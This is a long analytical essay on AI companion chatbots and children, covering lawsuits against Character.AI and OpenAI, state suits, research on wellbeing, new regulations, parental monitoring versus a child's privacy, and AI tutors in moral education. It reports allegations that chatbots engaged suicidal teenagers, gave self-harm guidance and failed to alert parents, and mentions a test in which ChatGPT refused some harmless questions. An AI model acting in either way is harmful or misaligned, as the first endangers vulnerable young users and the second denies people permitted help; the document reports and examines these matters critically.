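Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Garcia's lawyers, at the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), brought claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, some on her own behalf and some for her son's estate.

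Garcia alleged that her son felt he had fallen in love with one of the app's characters, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the company didn't tell her or offer him help. According to Quimbee's summary of her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, his therapist didn't know that he used the app and blamed social media, and his parents had taken away his phone. Google has said that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

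The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected Garcia's claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. She let nearly all the other claims proceed, including those against Google. Her order did not determine why Garcia's son died, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

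The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the app's characters write. The Free Speech Center reports that Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on this right, but was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls her reluctance plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the difficult question is who is speaking. FIRE, an American free-speech group, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and explains that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

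Conway also had to decide whether an app is a product, because strict product liability doesn't normally apply to ideas or information. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman objected that nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it says. That is a fair criticism of a claim that a character was too affectionate, but a missing age check is a defect whatever the characters say. He also argued that the lack of age checks can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, although it didn't rule on chatbots.

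In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others. The families were from Colorado, Florida, New York and Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*. A settlement is neither a finding nor an admission of fault. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's early ruling, which other courts may follow or ignore.

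Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes the company's reference to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and families with new claims would have to wait alongside its other creditors. It is also unclear what will happen to years of teenagers' private conversations. A buyer might want them, and parents who let a child use the app in 2024 didn't choose that buyer. Sullivan (2026), in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, reports that a judge approved a privacy ombudsman for the case on 17 November, with a narrower role than a group of state attorneys general had asked for.

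### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

The parents in case C fear a death like that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn about its dangers, and that the company broke California's law against unfair business practices. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the Raines can prove this, it will help them show that a safer design was available.

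On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve, acknowledging that they work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This is the closest OpenAI has come to an admission in the case, but it has not conceded that such a failure contributed to Adam's death.

In its formal answer that November, OpenAI said that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid them to use the service for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

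The argument based on the terms of use is weaker than the other two. A manufacturer usually remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and a company that writes a rule about self-harm has evidently foreseen that some users will talk about it. Under American law a minor can also usually cancel a contract, and the parents may never have agreed to one. The argument that Adam was already at risk is more serious because it disputes causation, which the Raines have to prove.

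No court has ruled on any of this. On 3 February, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco County Superior Court placed the Raines' suit in a single proceeding with 11 others from around California, many of them about adults. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated searches of the same company records, but a family whose case was already under way has to wait for the rest. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

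One of the newer suits shows how a use that parents allow can change. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for occasional questions about homework, cameras and hiking routes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account that he began discussing philosophy with it in January 2026 and that the conversations became darker over three months. They allege that, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. No court has tested their account. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility in such cases as an open question.

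Federal courts have issued one later ruling, in a suit over a murder-suicide by an adult. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the judge refused to pause the case for a similar one in state court. He did not consider whether OpenAI was liable.

### Suits by states and over children's data

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is and that the chatbot has given children guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with Florida on rules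 for the whole industry.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents, and they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app as examples (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent or age checks. On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data in a federal court in California.

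Texas followed on 23 October and Oregon on 17 November. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 any child over 13 could open an account without OpenAI confirming a parent's permission, and that younger children could do so without an age check, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). If true, this damages the defence OpenAI used against the Raines, because the company would have relied on parental permission it never confirmed. Oregon's figure of at least $2 billion is less persuasive, because it depends on how many of the state's children use or could use ChatGPT, and most of them have presumably come to no harm.

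Oregon also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people rely on ChatGPT too much and that some young people feel unable to make any decision without telling it everything. His remark shows that the company knew about dependence, but not how common or harmful it is. No judge in any of these state suits has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### How a parent's permission affects a claim

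In a defective design claim, the family has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous and that the defect helped cause the harm. The parents' permission is a weak defence, because someone who lets a child use an app hasn't agreed to a hidden defect in it. The parents' carelessness may matter more. In most American states a court won't hold a parent's negligence against the child's own claim, including one brought for the child's estate, but a jury can reduce what parents recover for their own loss. If a jury valued a mother's loss at $1 million and found her 20% at fault, she would typically receive $800,000.

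Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing, when sued, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If other courts adopt Conway's reasoning about Google, the supplier of a model may also be liable for an app or toy that another company builds with it. Goldman thinks suppliers would then stop letting others build on their models, which would leave parents with fewer products to choose from.

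The parents' permission can help them in a **failure-to-warn** claim. Garcia said that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted that as enough for the claim to continue. Goldman asks whether a mother who didn't use the app would ever have seen the warning. A notice on the child's screen wouldn't reach a parent who doesn't know about the account, so that parent would have to argue that the company should have warned them another way, such as through the app's age rating. Parents who read a clear warning and allowed the app anyway have the weakest claim.

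**Deceptive claims to parents.** If a company called its chatbot safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, the parents' permission resulted from the deception and can't excuse it. State officials can usually bring such a case without proving that a particular parent relied on the claim or that a particular child suffered. This makes deception easier to prove than a defect that caused a death, which is probably why the states' suits centre on it. It also hardly matters if parents were careless in trusting the claim, since consumer law protects people who believe advertisements.

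The right kind of permission can entirely defeat a claim that a company collected a child's data without consent. Under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998), companies covered by the law must obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. A parent who never noticed the account has not consented, even if they were inattentive. The act doesn't cover teenagers, and families can't sue under it, so they have to sue under another law. Garcia argued that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves with her son's data, and Conway let the claim proceed. Goldman objects that nearly every business keeps its customers' data, so the argument would make ordinary commerce unlawful.

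In case C the parents gave permission on condition that the company would alert them to danger. If the company promised alerts and its system failed, they could argue that the product was defective and that the promise misled them. Their case would be weaker if the company had sent three alerts and they had read none, but the girl's own claim would largely survive.

### What studies show about companions and wellbeing

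To win on defective design or failure to warn, a family has to show that the chatbot caused the harm, and research on teenagers does little to establish this. Most studies survey teenagers only once. In the Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers that produced the three-in-four figure, about a third said that talking to an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. About a third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. A teenager may give either answer because the companion has displaced her friends, or because she had few friends to begin with.

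In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 3,843 adolescents in China twice. Those with more mental health problems at the first survey were more likely to depend on AI by the second, but those who depended on AI at the first survey did not later develop more mental health problems. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse. But the study asked about AI in general rather than companion chatbots, and the average effect could be close to zero even if a few teenagers were badly harmed.

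The best experiments have used adults. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different kinds of voice and conversation. People who chose to use it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the amount of use was not randomised, so, as with a survey, longer use may not have caused the difference. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that adults felt less lonely right after talking to a companion, about as much as after talking to another person. Both results could be true of the same teenager, who might feel less lonely after each conversation but become lonelier over several months.

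Researchers can't ethically assign fourteen-year-olds at random to have an AI romantic partner. They could pay some existing users to stop for a month and compare them with others who continued. They could also study what happened when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, because those teenagers had not chosen to stop. However, many of them probably moved to another app, which would complicate the study.

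Even a large study would not settle what happened to one child. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users is more than a million people a week. Many of them would have been at risk without ChatGPT, so a death that follows such a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot was to blame. But a court can examine the conversation itself, which surveys can't. If the record shows a chatbot discouraging a child from telling his parents, a jury could reasonably find that it contributed to his death, even if chatbots have no effect on teenagers on average.

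### What the new rules leave to parents

Lawmakers can regulate a product without proving that it harmed a particular child. They have done so in quite different ways, each leaving a different decision to the family.

| Rule | Main requirement | What parents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Tell users that they are talking to AI, and keep a protocol for suicidal users | Whether the child uses a companion, and how much |
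| California, SB 1119 | Risk assessments and independent audits | The same, with better-checked products |
| Character.AI's own rule | No open-ended chat under 18 | Nothing on that app |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill | Age checks, and no AI companions for minors | Nothing about companions |
| CHAT Act, a US Senate bill | A parent's consent before a minor uses a companion | Whether to consent |
| Australian codes | Age checks for sexual and self-harm material | Everything about friendship and dependence |
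| Chinese rules, as drafted | A guardian's consent, with controls over time and characters | Whether to consent, and daily limits |
| EU AI Act | Tell users that they are talking to AI, and don't exploit children's vulnerabilities | Whether the child uses a companion |

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement for companies. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, companies must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take steps to keep the companion from producing sexual images for minors. The reminder does little for a teenager like the one in case C, who designed the character herself and knows it is not human. The law's more useful provision lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family may find it easier to prove that a company had no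 suicide protocol than to prove that its chatbot was defective.

The risk assessments and audits that SB 1119 requires cover things that parents can't see. Companies must also document their compliance and show certain records on request to the attorney general, who enforces the law, according to Mondaq. An audit can improve the product even if parents never read it. But its value depends on the auditors having a standard, and the studies above don't show how much companionship is too much. The audits also don't start until January 2029, when the girl in case C will already be 16 or 17.

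A ban on minors' use avoids that problem but overrules parents who have thought about it carefully. Governor Newsom vetoed such a bill in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it that month, makes no exception for parental consent. A ban is easier to defend for a companion that acts as a thirteen-year-old's girlfriend than for a character that helps a shy sixteen-year-old practise conversation. A ban would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, and courts still disagree about whether a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI's rule doesn't raise the First Amendment question because a private company made it, but the girl's parents could not have overruled it.

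Consent rules such as the CHAT Act and the Chinese draft leave the decision to parents. China's internet regulator published the draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. Under the draft, guardians could block particular characters and limit the time and money a child spends. These powers are useful to attentive parents, but consent gives the least protection to children whose parents click "agree" without reading. Teenagers who most need someone to talk to may also be the least willing to ask for permission.

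Australia's codes cover what a chatbot says, so a companion that never mentions sex or self-harm can still encourage a child to talk to it for six hours a day. The European Parliament voted in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parents able to consent from 13, but the vote is not binding. A new EU directive on product liability may have more effect. It expressly counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. European families will therefore not have to argue, as Garcia did, that an app is a product, but they will still have to show that it was defective and caused the harm.

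Nearly all these rules depend on the company knowing the user's age, which companion services often accept without checking. From January 2027, a California law, AB 1856, will require operating system makers to ask for age information when someone sets up an account and to give apps an age range on request. Parents often set up a child's first phone, so a mother who enters the wrong birth year to get her son a game may also switch off the protections on his chatbot. It would then be harder for her to blame the company for treating him as an adult.

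## Monitoring children through AI and the child's privacy

The parents in case C let their fourteen-year-old daughter use a companion chatbot on condition that the company would alert them to danger. They could have chosen to see nothing, or insisted on reading everything she writes. The best choice depends on how well the alerts work and how much she needs privacy from her parents.

### What current tools do

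Monitoring means gathering information about what a child does so that an adult can act on it. Parents can get activity summaries (such as hours spent or topics discussed), alerts about signs of danger, or full transcripts of the child's conversations. Companies usually offer these alongside time limits and content filters, which restrict what the child can do but tell parents very little.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, reduce sensitive content, and turn off features such as voice. They can't read the teenager's conversations, and OpenAI's support staff won't give them a transcript. OpenAI may alert parents to a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating after trained reviewers have assessed it. It may also alert them when it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations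 about violence. The alert describes only the type of concern. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

OpenAI's reviewers may therefore learn things about a teenager that her parents don't. A setting also lets the company use her conversations to improve its models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed this setting as off by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, but by October the default was on. Only the parent can change it while the accounts are linked.

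Character.AI offers parents a weekly summary of the time a teenager spends on the app and the characters they use most. The teenager has to switch it on, according to the company's text as copied by ConductAtlas. The summary leaves out the conversations, according to Waters (2025) in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*. The feature matters less now that the company has ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a list of up to ten topics a teenager has discussed with the company's assistant in the past week. The teenager sees the same list as her parents.

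Bark, an American phone-monitoring service, scans a child's messages and alerts parents when its software detects a problem. Many American schools use programs such as Gaggle, which scans what pupils write in their school accounts. A parent who knows the child's password can read everything without any special tool. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to give parents tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" a child's chatbot use "at scale".

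### Missed cases and false alarms

Independent tests suggest that alerts to parents are unreliable. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicide and self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that parents who haven't linked accounts get no alerts, even though their teenagers get the teen version of ChatGPT. Many parents probably haven't linked accounts, since Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues, mainly from experience with social media, that most families don't understand or don't adopt parental controls.

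*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports a more systematic test that replayed risky conversations in seven categories. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts only sporadically, and those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions. The paper recommends alerts for more categories. But OpenAI never promised alerts about hate speech, and a teenager who repeats a vile joke needs a conversation at home more than an alert from a company. The sporadic alerts about physical harm are a more serious failure because parents rely on them.

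Software that scans for danger will always miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. Suppose 10,000 teenagers use a chatbot in one week and 15 of them are seriously considering suicide, the same proportion that OpenAI estimated for all its users. Software that misses a third will flag 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other teenagers, it will raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one alert in six will be correct. Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but reviewing takes time, which may partly explain why ChatGPT's alerts arrived so late.

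Schools have more experience of false alarms. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the monitoring software Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. In a 2023 RAND study, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, Ayer and colleagues heard from school staff who believed such software had identified pupils they would otherwise have missed, but found little evidence of how accurate it was or whether it did more good than harm. Saving one child might justify many false alerts, but a girl who gets a frightened lecture over an English essay may be more careful about what she writes afterwards.

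### How parents find things out

Psychologists used to measure parental monitoring by asking how much parents knew about their child's friends, money and whereabouts. They found that the children of well-informed parents got into less trouble, and concluded that parents should watch their children closely. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr questioned this conclusion in *Parental Monitoring* (2000). They studied 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and separated three ways parents could learn things: the child could tell them freely, the parents could ask, or the parents could require the child to report where they were going. Most of what parents knew came from the child telling them freely.

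A single survey can't show whether parents' knowledge leads to good behaviour or the reverse, since a teenager who behaves well has less to hide. Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010) therefore followed 938 younger teenagers and their parents over two years. What the teenagers disclosed predicted their parents' later knowledge better than the parents' monitoring did. However, *Revisiting Parental Monitoring* (Laird, Marrero and Sentse, 2010) found that parents' questions were associated with less antisocial behaviour among teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised.

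Intrusive monitoring may leave parents knowing less about their children. Hawk and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch teenagers from the age of about 13. When teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy, the parents tended to know less about them a year later. For fathers, this was partly because the teenagers had become more secretive.

These findings don't transfer directly to chatbots. Swedish parents in 2000 had no chatbot transcripts, which can record a child's most private thoughts. Reading them would tell parents a great deal at first, but a child who learns that her parents read her conversations can open a second account on a friend's phone or stop writing about anything important.

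Studies of parental-control apps are consistent with this worry but can't prove it. Ghosh and colleagues (2018) read 736 reviews of such apps by children aged 8 to 19, and 76% of the reviews gave the app one star. Many complained that the apps invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Children who are content with an app seldom review it, so the percentage is poor evidence about typical families. In a survey of 215 parents and teenagers, the same research group found that teenagers whose parents used these apps had experienced more online risks than other teenagers. Parents may have installed the apps because their child was already in trouble, so this is only weak evidence that the apps do harm, but it doesn't support the belief that they keep children safe.

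*What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts about AI companions by parents and teenagers. Parents raised attachment and dependence nearly as often as teenagers did (16% against 19%), because long hours and late nights are easy to notice. But when a teenager turns to a companion for emotional support, nothing outside the conversation shows it, and the paper concludes that parents will learn of it only if the child tells them. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, but this difference in visibility probably holds for most families.

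### Why a child needs privacy

Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The word "arbitrary" leaves room for parents to monitor a child for a good reason. In General Comment 25, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wrote that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and should respect the child's evolving capacities. It also warned that careless monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline or searching for sensitive information.

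In *The Internet, Children, and Privacy* (2013), the philosopher Kay Mathiesen argues that parents ought not to monitor what their children read and write online, because giving children privacy respects the abilities they already have and helps them develop those they'll need for independence and relationships.

Children need practice making decisions, and it is hard to practise while being watched. A girl deciding whether to drop a friend may want to talk it over with a chatbot, change her mind twice and never mention it to anyone. If she expects her mother to read the conversation, she may write what her mother would approve of.

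Privacy also lets a child choose whom to trust. James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people maintain different relationships partly by controlling what each person knows about them. A fourteen-year-old can show her father that she trusts him by telling him something he couldn't have found out himself, but not by telling him something he has already read.

Finally, some children need help that their parents would oppose. The sixteen-year-old in case D who doubts the creed may want to ask about other religions. A gay teenager may fear being thrown out, and a child whose parent hurts them may have nobody else at home to tell. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports that experts feared constant oversight would destroy the openness that makes a companion useful. Outside a crisis, they preferred that the AI suggest resources or encourage the child to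 involve a parent, about bullying for example. Parents wanted to know more, and nearly everyone would sympathise with the one who said of a suicidal message, "100% contact me."

Mathiesen's argument is convincing for teenagers but goes too far for small children, who can't yet recognise many dangers. It also conflicts with the idea that parents who delegate a task should be able to check on the delegate. Parents can't read an AI companion's replies without reading what the child wrote, but they can check the product in other ways, such as talking to it themselves, reading independent tests and looking at a list of topics. An AI tutor is less of a problem, because reading a boy's exchange about fractions is much like looking in his exercise book.

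### SB 1119 and dangerous parents

From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will require companies to act when they find a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), they must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child they are doing so, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. They must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* reports that OpenAI publicly supported the law.

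According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an earlier draft would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a harm the bill covered, including financial harm. The final law requires companies to tell parents much less and protects the child's privacy better, but its notices may come too late. Mathias Habib's parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and a company might not have judged that threat imminent.

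The main objection to notifying parents is that the parent may be the danger. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her, and the linked account is his. An alert could put her in more danger. SB 1119 partly meets this objection, because the company needn't notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. But the company knows only what she has written, so if she didn't say why she wanted to die, it would have no reason to withhold the alert.

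SB 1119 permits a company to avoid this risk by always connecting children to a crisis line, but the parents in case C would then get no alert even if they had linked their account. The law also requires a company to notify a parent, if practicable, when it learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, but it states no exception for a dangerous parent.

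Children would be safer if they could name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts instead of or as well as a parent. OpenAI already lets adults choose a "Trusted Contact" for suicide concerns, but doesn't offer this to teenagers. The child should be able to choose without a parent's approval, since a violent parent would refuse it. Some children would name a friend of their own age, so the company would need to check that the contact was an adult.

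### Case C at nine, thirteen and seventeen

A workable rule is that parents should normally see the least they need to protect a child of a given age from serious harm. They may see more when they have a specific reason to fear such harm. They should tell the child what they are reading and why, and stop on a date they have set. The table applies the rule to the girl in case C at three ages.

| Age | No access | Alerts only | Transcripts |
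|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Too little, since she may not recognise danger | Too little on their own | Reasonable if she knows about them |
| Thirteen | Too little, since the companion may be the only one she tells | Best starting point, with a list of topics she can also see | Only after a specific sign of danger |
| Seventeen | Reasonable if another adult would get an alert in a crisis | Best if she helped choose who gets them | Only in an emergency |

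A nine-year-old probably shouldn't have an AI companion in the evening. If her parents allow a chatbot, they could keep it on a shared tablet in the living room and tell her that they sometimes read what she writes. She is still entitled to some privacy, such as a diary that nobody opens.

Reading a child's AI transcripts does much more harm once she is thirteen, because she has more to confide and more ways to hide it. Bad moods, falling marks or a boyfriend her parents dislike wouldn't justify it, but they could read the transcripts if she had unexplained injuries, suddenly refused to eat, or an adult stranger asked her to keep secrets. Even then, they should read only the relevant days, with her if possible. They could read without telling her first if they had good reason to think a warning would put her in more danger, for example because she would delete the evidence of who was threatening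 her.

A seventeen-year-old will be free of parental controls within a year and needs practice in managing without them. On an ordinary day, her parents need to see almost nothing. Her age matters much less in an emergency, because someone about to kill herself needs help at once, however mature she is.

She is now fourteen and knows that alerts exist but not what triggers them. Her parents could look this up with her and agree on who else should receive the alerts. They shouldn't assume she is well because the company hasn't contacted them. The most useful thing they can do is ask about the character she designed and listen without changing the settings.

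## Whether moral education can be delegated to a machine

Moral education is the forming of a child's moral beliefs, motives, judgement and habits, and much of it is unplanned. Parents who secretly read their daughter's messages, for example, teach her something about honesty, whatever they have told her about lying. The parents in case D, by contrast, have planned their moral teaching, using an AI tutor that teaches one creed as true, and presumably that creed's view of right and wrong as well.

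How much software can contribute to a child's moral education depends on which part we mean. Suppose a nine-year-old finds a classmate's lunch money on the floor. She needs to know that keeping it would be stealing, and why stealing is wrong. She also has to judge particular cases, such as whether she may keep a coin when nobody can tell whose it is. She has to care that the other child will go hungry. And she needs the habit of giving things back without having to persuade herself each time.

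### What a teacher contributes

Aristotle stressed habit in moral education, writing in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. On his account, the teacher, often a parent, gets the child to act well until she enjoys it, and arguments about ethics have little effect on her before then. He thought judgement comes later because it takes experience, so a young person can be good at geometry but not yet wise. He also thought a father's instructions work partly because his children already love him.

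The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg was more interested in reasons. He asked boys about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and sorted their reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. He thought children advance by noticing that their present reasoning fails, so he wanted teachers to give pupils a hard case, get them to argue about it, and make sure they hear reasoning slightly better than their own. In the experimental schools he later helped set up, pupils and teachers made rules together, and teachers argued for their own views too.

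Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, based her account of moral education on care. In *Caring* (1984) she described care as a relation in which one person attends closely to another's needs and the other recognises it. In her account, teachers show children how to care by caring for them, talk with them, and give them practice in looking after others. They also do what Noddings called confirmation, which only someone who knows the child well can do. When a child has done wrong, the teacher looks for the best motive that fits the facts and tells him, for example, that he lied to protect a friend.

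In *A Theory of Moral Education*, the British philosopher Michael Hand asks how adults can secure children's commitment to moral rules when reasonable people disagree about morality. He argues that some basic rules have a sound justification. People are roughly equal in strength, care more about their families than about strangers, and compete for scarce things, so groups drift into conflict unless their members hold themselves and each other to rules against killing, stealing and cheating. He concludes that adults should teach these rules as justified, but that on controversial questions, such as whether to eat meat, they should explain the arguments and let children decide.

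Hand divides the teacher's work into moral inquiry, which means examining the reasons for rules, and moral formation, which means cultivating the intentions, feelings and habits that go with them. One of his critics, John White, imagined a pupil who says that stealing sweets from a newsagent won't cause society to collapse. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, replies that her habits and her dread of feeling guilty should stop her in the shop. The reasons for the rule are meant for calmer moments, when she wonders whether those habits are worth having.

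On Hand's account, then, software that explained perfectly why theft is wrong would have provided only half of a moral education. Software could do much of what Kohlberg wanted, since it can set dilemmas and supply arguments at any level, although a child alone with a tutor has no classmates to disagree with. It could do much less of what Noddings wanted, because a child can't learn to look after someone by practising on a tutor that needs nothing from her.

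### Three arguments against delegation

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another decade in poor health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Most readers will find this shallow, though nobody would think it shallow to use an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Sparrow's explanation goes roughly as follows:

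1. Moral advice gets its weight partly from the person who gives it.
2. An adviser earns that weight by having lived a life that shows some understanding of what is at stake, and by standing behind the advice.
3. We can tell wise advisers from glib ones only because people have histories, faces and voices, and can feel remorse.
4. Machines have none of these in the sense that matters.
5. So a machine can give moral advice only in the way that a book can.

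This becomes an argument about children only if they need something from a moral teacher that a book can't give. Sparrow supports this premise by pointing out that the main principles of ethics would fit on a short handout, but reading it wouldn't make anyone good. When a teacher does inspire pupils to become better people, Sparrow credits the teacher's wisdom and experience.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. She points out that when people found racist results in Google's VisionAI, they blamed its makers and not the algorithm. If a teacher must be someone we can blame for teaching badly, software can't be a teacher.

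Another argument is that a small child comes to care about what the people who love her care about, because she wants to please them and be like them. Software doesn't love her, the argument goes, so it can't pass on moral concern in this way. Aristotle's remark about fathers supports the argument, and so does Noddings. But a child can also learn from a strict teacher whom she merely respects, so the argument doesn't cover everything she learns.

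The last argument is about testimony, meaning belief on someone's word. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who believes something is wrong only because somebody told her doesn't yet understand why. She can't explain it or work out what to do in a slightly different case. If moral education aims at understanding, a machine that offers only its word fails to provide it. However, a good AI tutor can also give reasons, ask for the child's reasons and change the example, so the argument applies only to tutors, human or AI, that just say what is right or wrong.

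### A storybook, a catechism and an insincere tutor

Other ways of teaching morality also fail some of these tests. One is the catechism, a set of questions and answers about a faith that children traditionally learn by heart. Another is instruction by an insincere tutor, who teaches a girl to help the poor while privately thinking that charity is foolish.

| Requirement | Storybook | Catechism | Insincere tutor | AI tutor |
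|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can take the blame | Author and publisher | The church | The tutor | The company, and parents who wrote instructions |
| The teacher means it | The author usually did | The church does | No | No, though the parents may |
| The teacher loves the child | No, but the person reading aloud often does | No, but the parent using it often does | Possibly | No |
| The child gets reasons | Sometimes, through the plot | Seldom | Yes, if he teaches well | Yes, unless the instructions prevent it |

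Children learn about courage and unfairness from stories, so something that isn't a moral agent can contribute to moral education. But children who learn from stories usually also learn from the people around them. A father might stop reading to ask his daughter whether the wolf was really wicked, and she also sees him treat a neighbour well.

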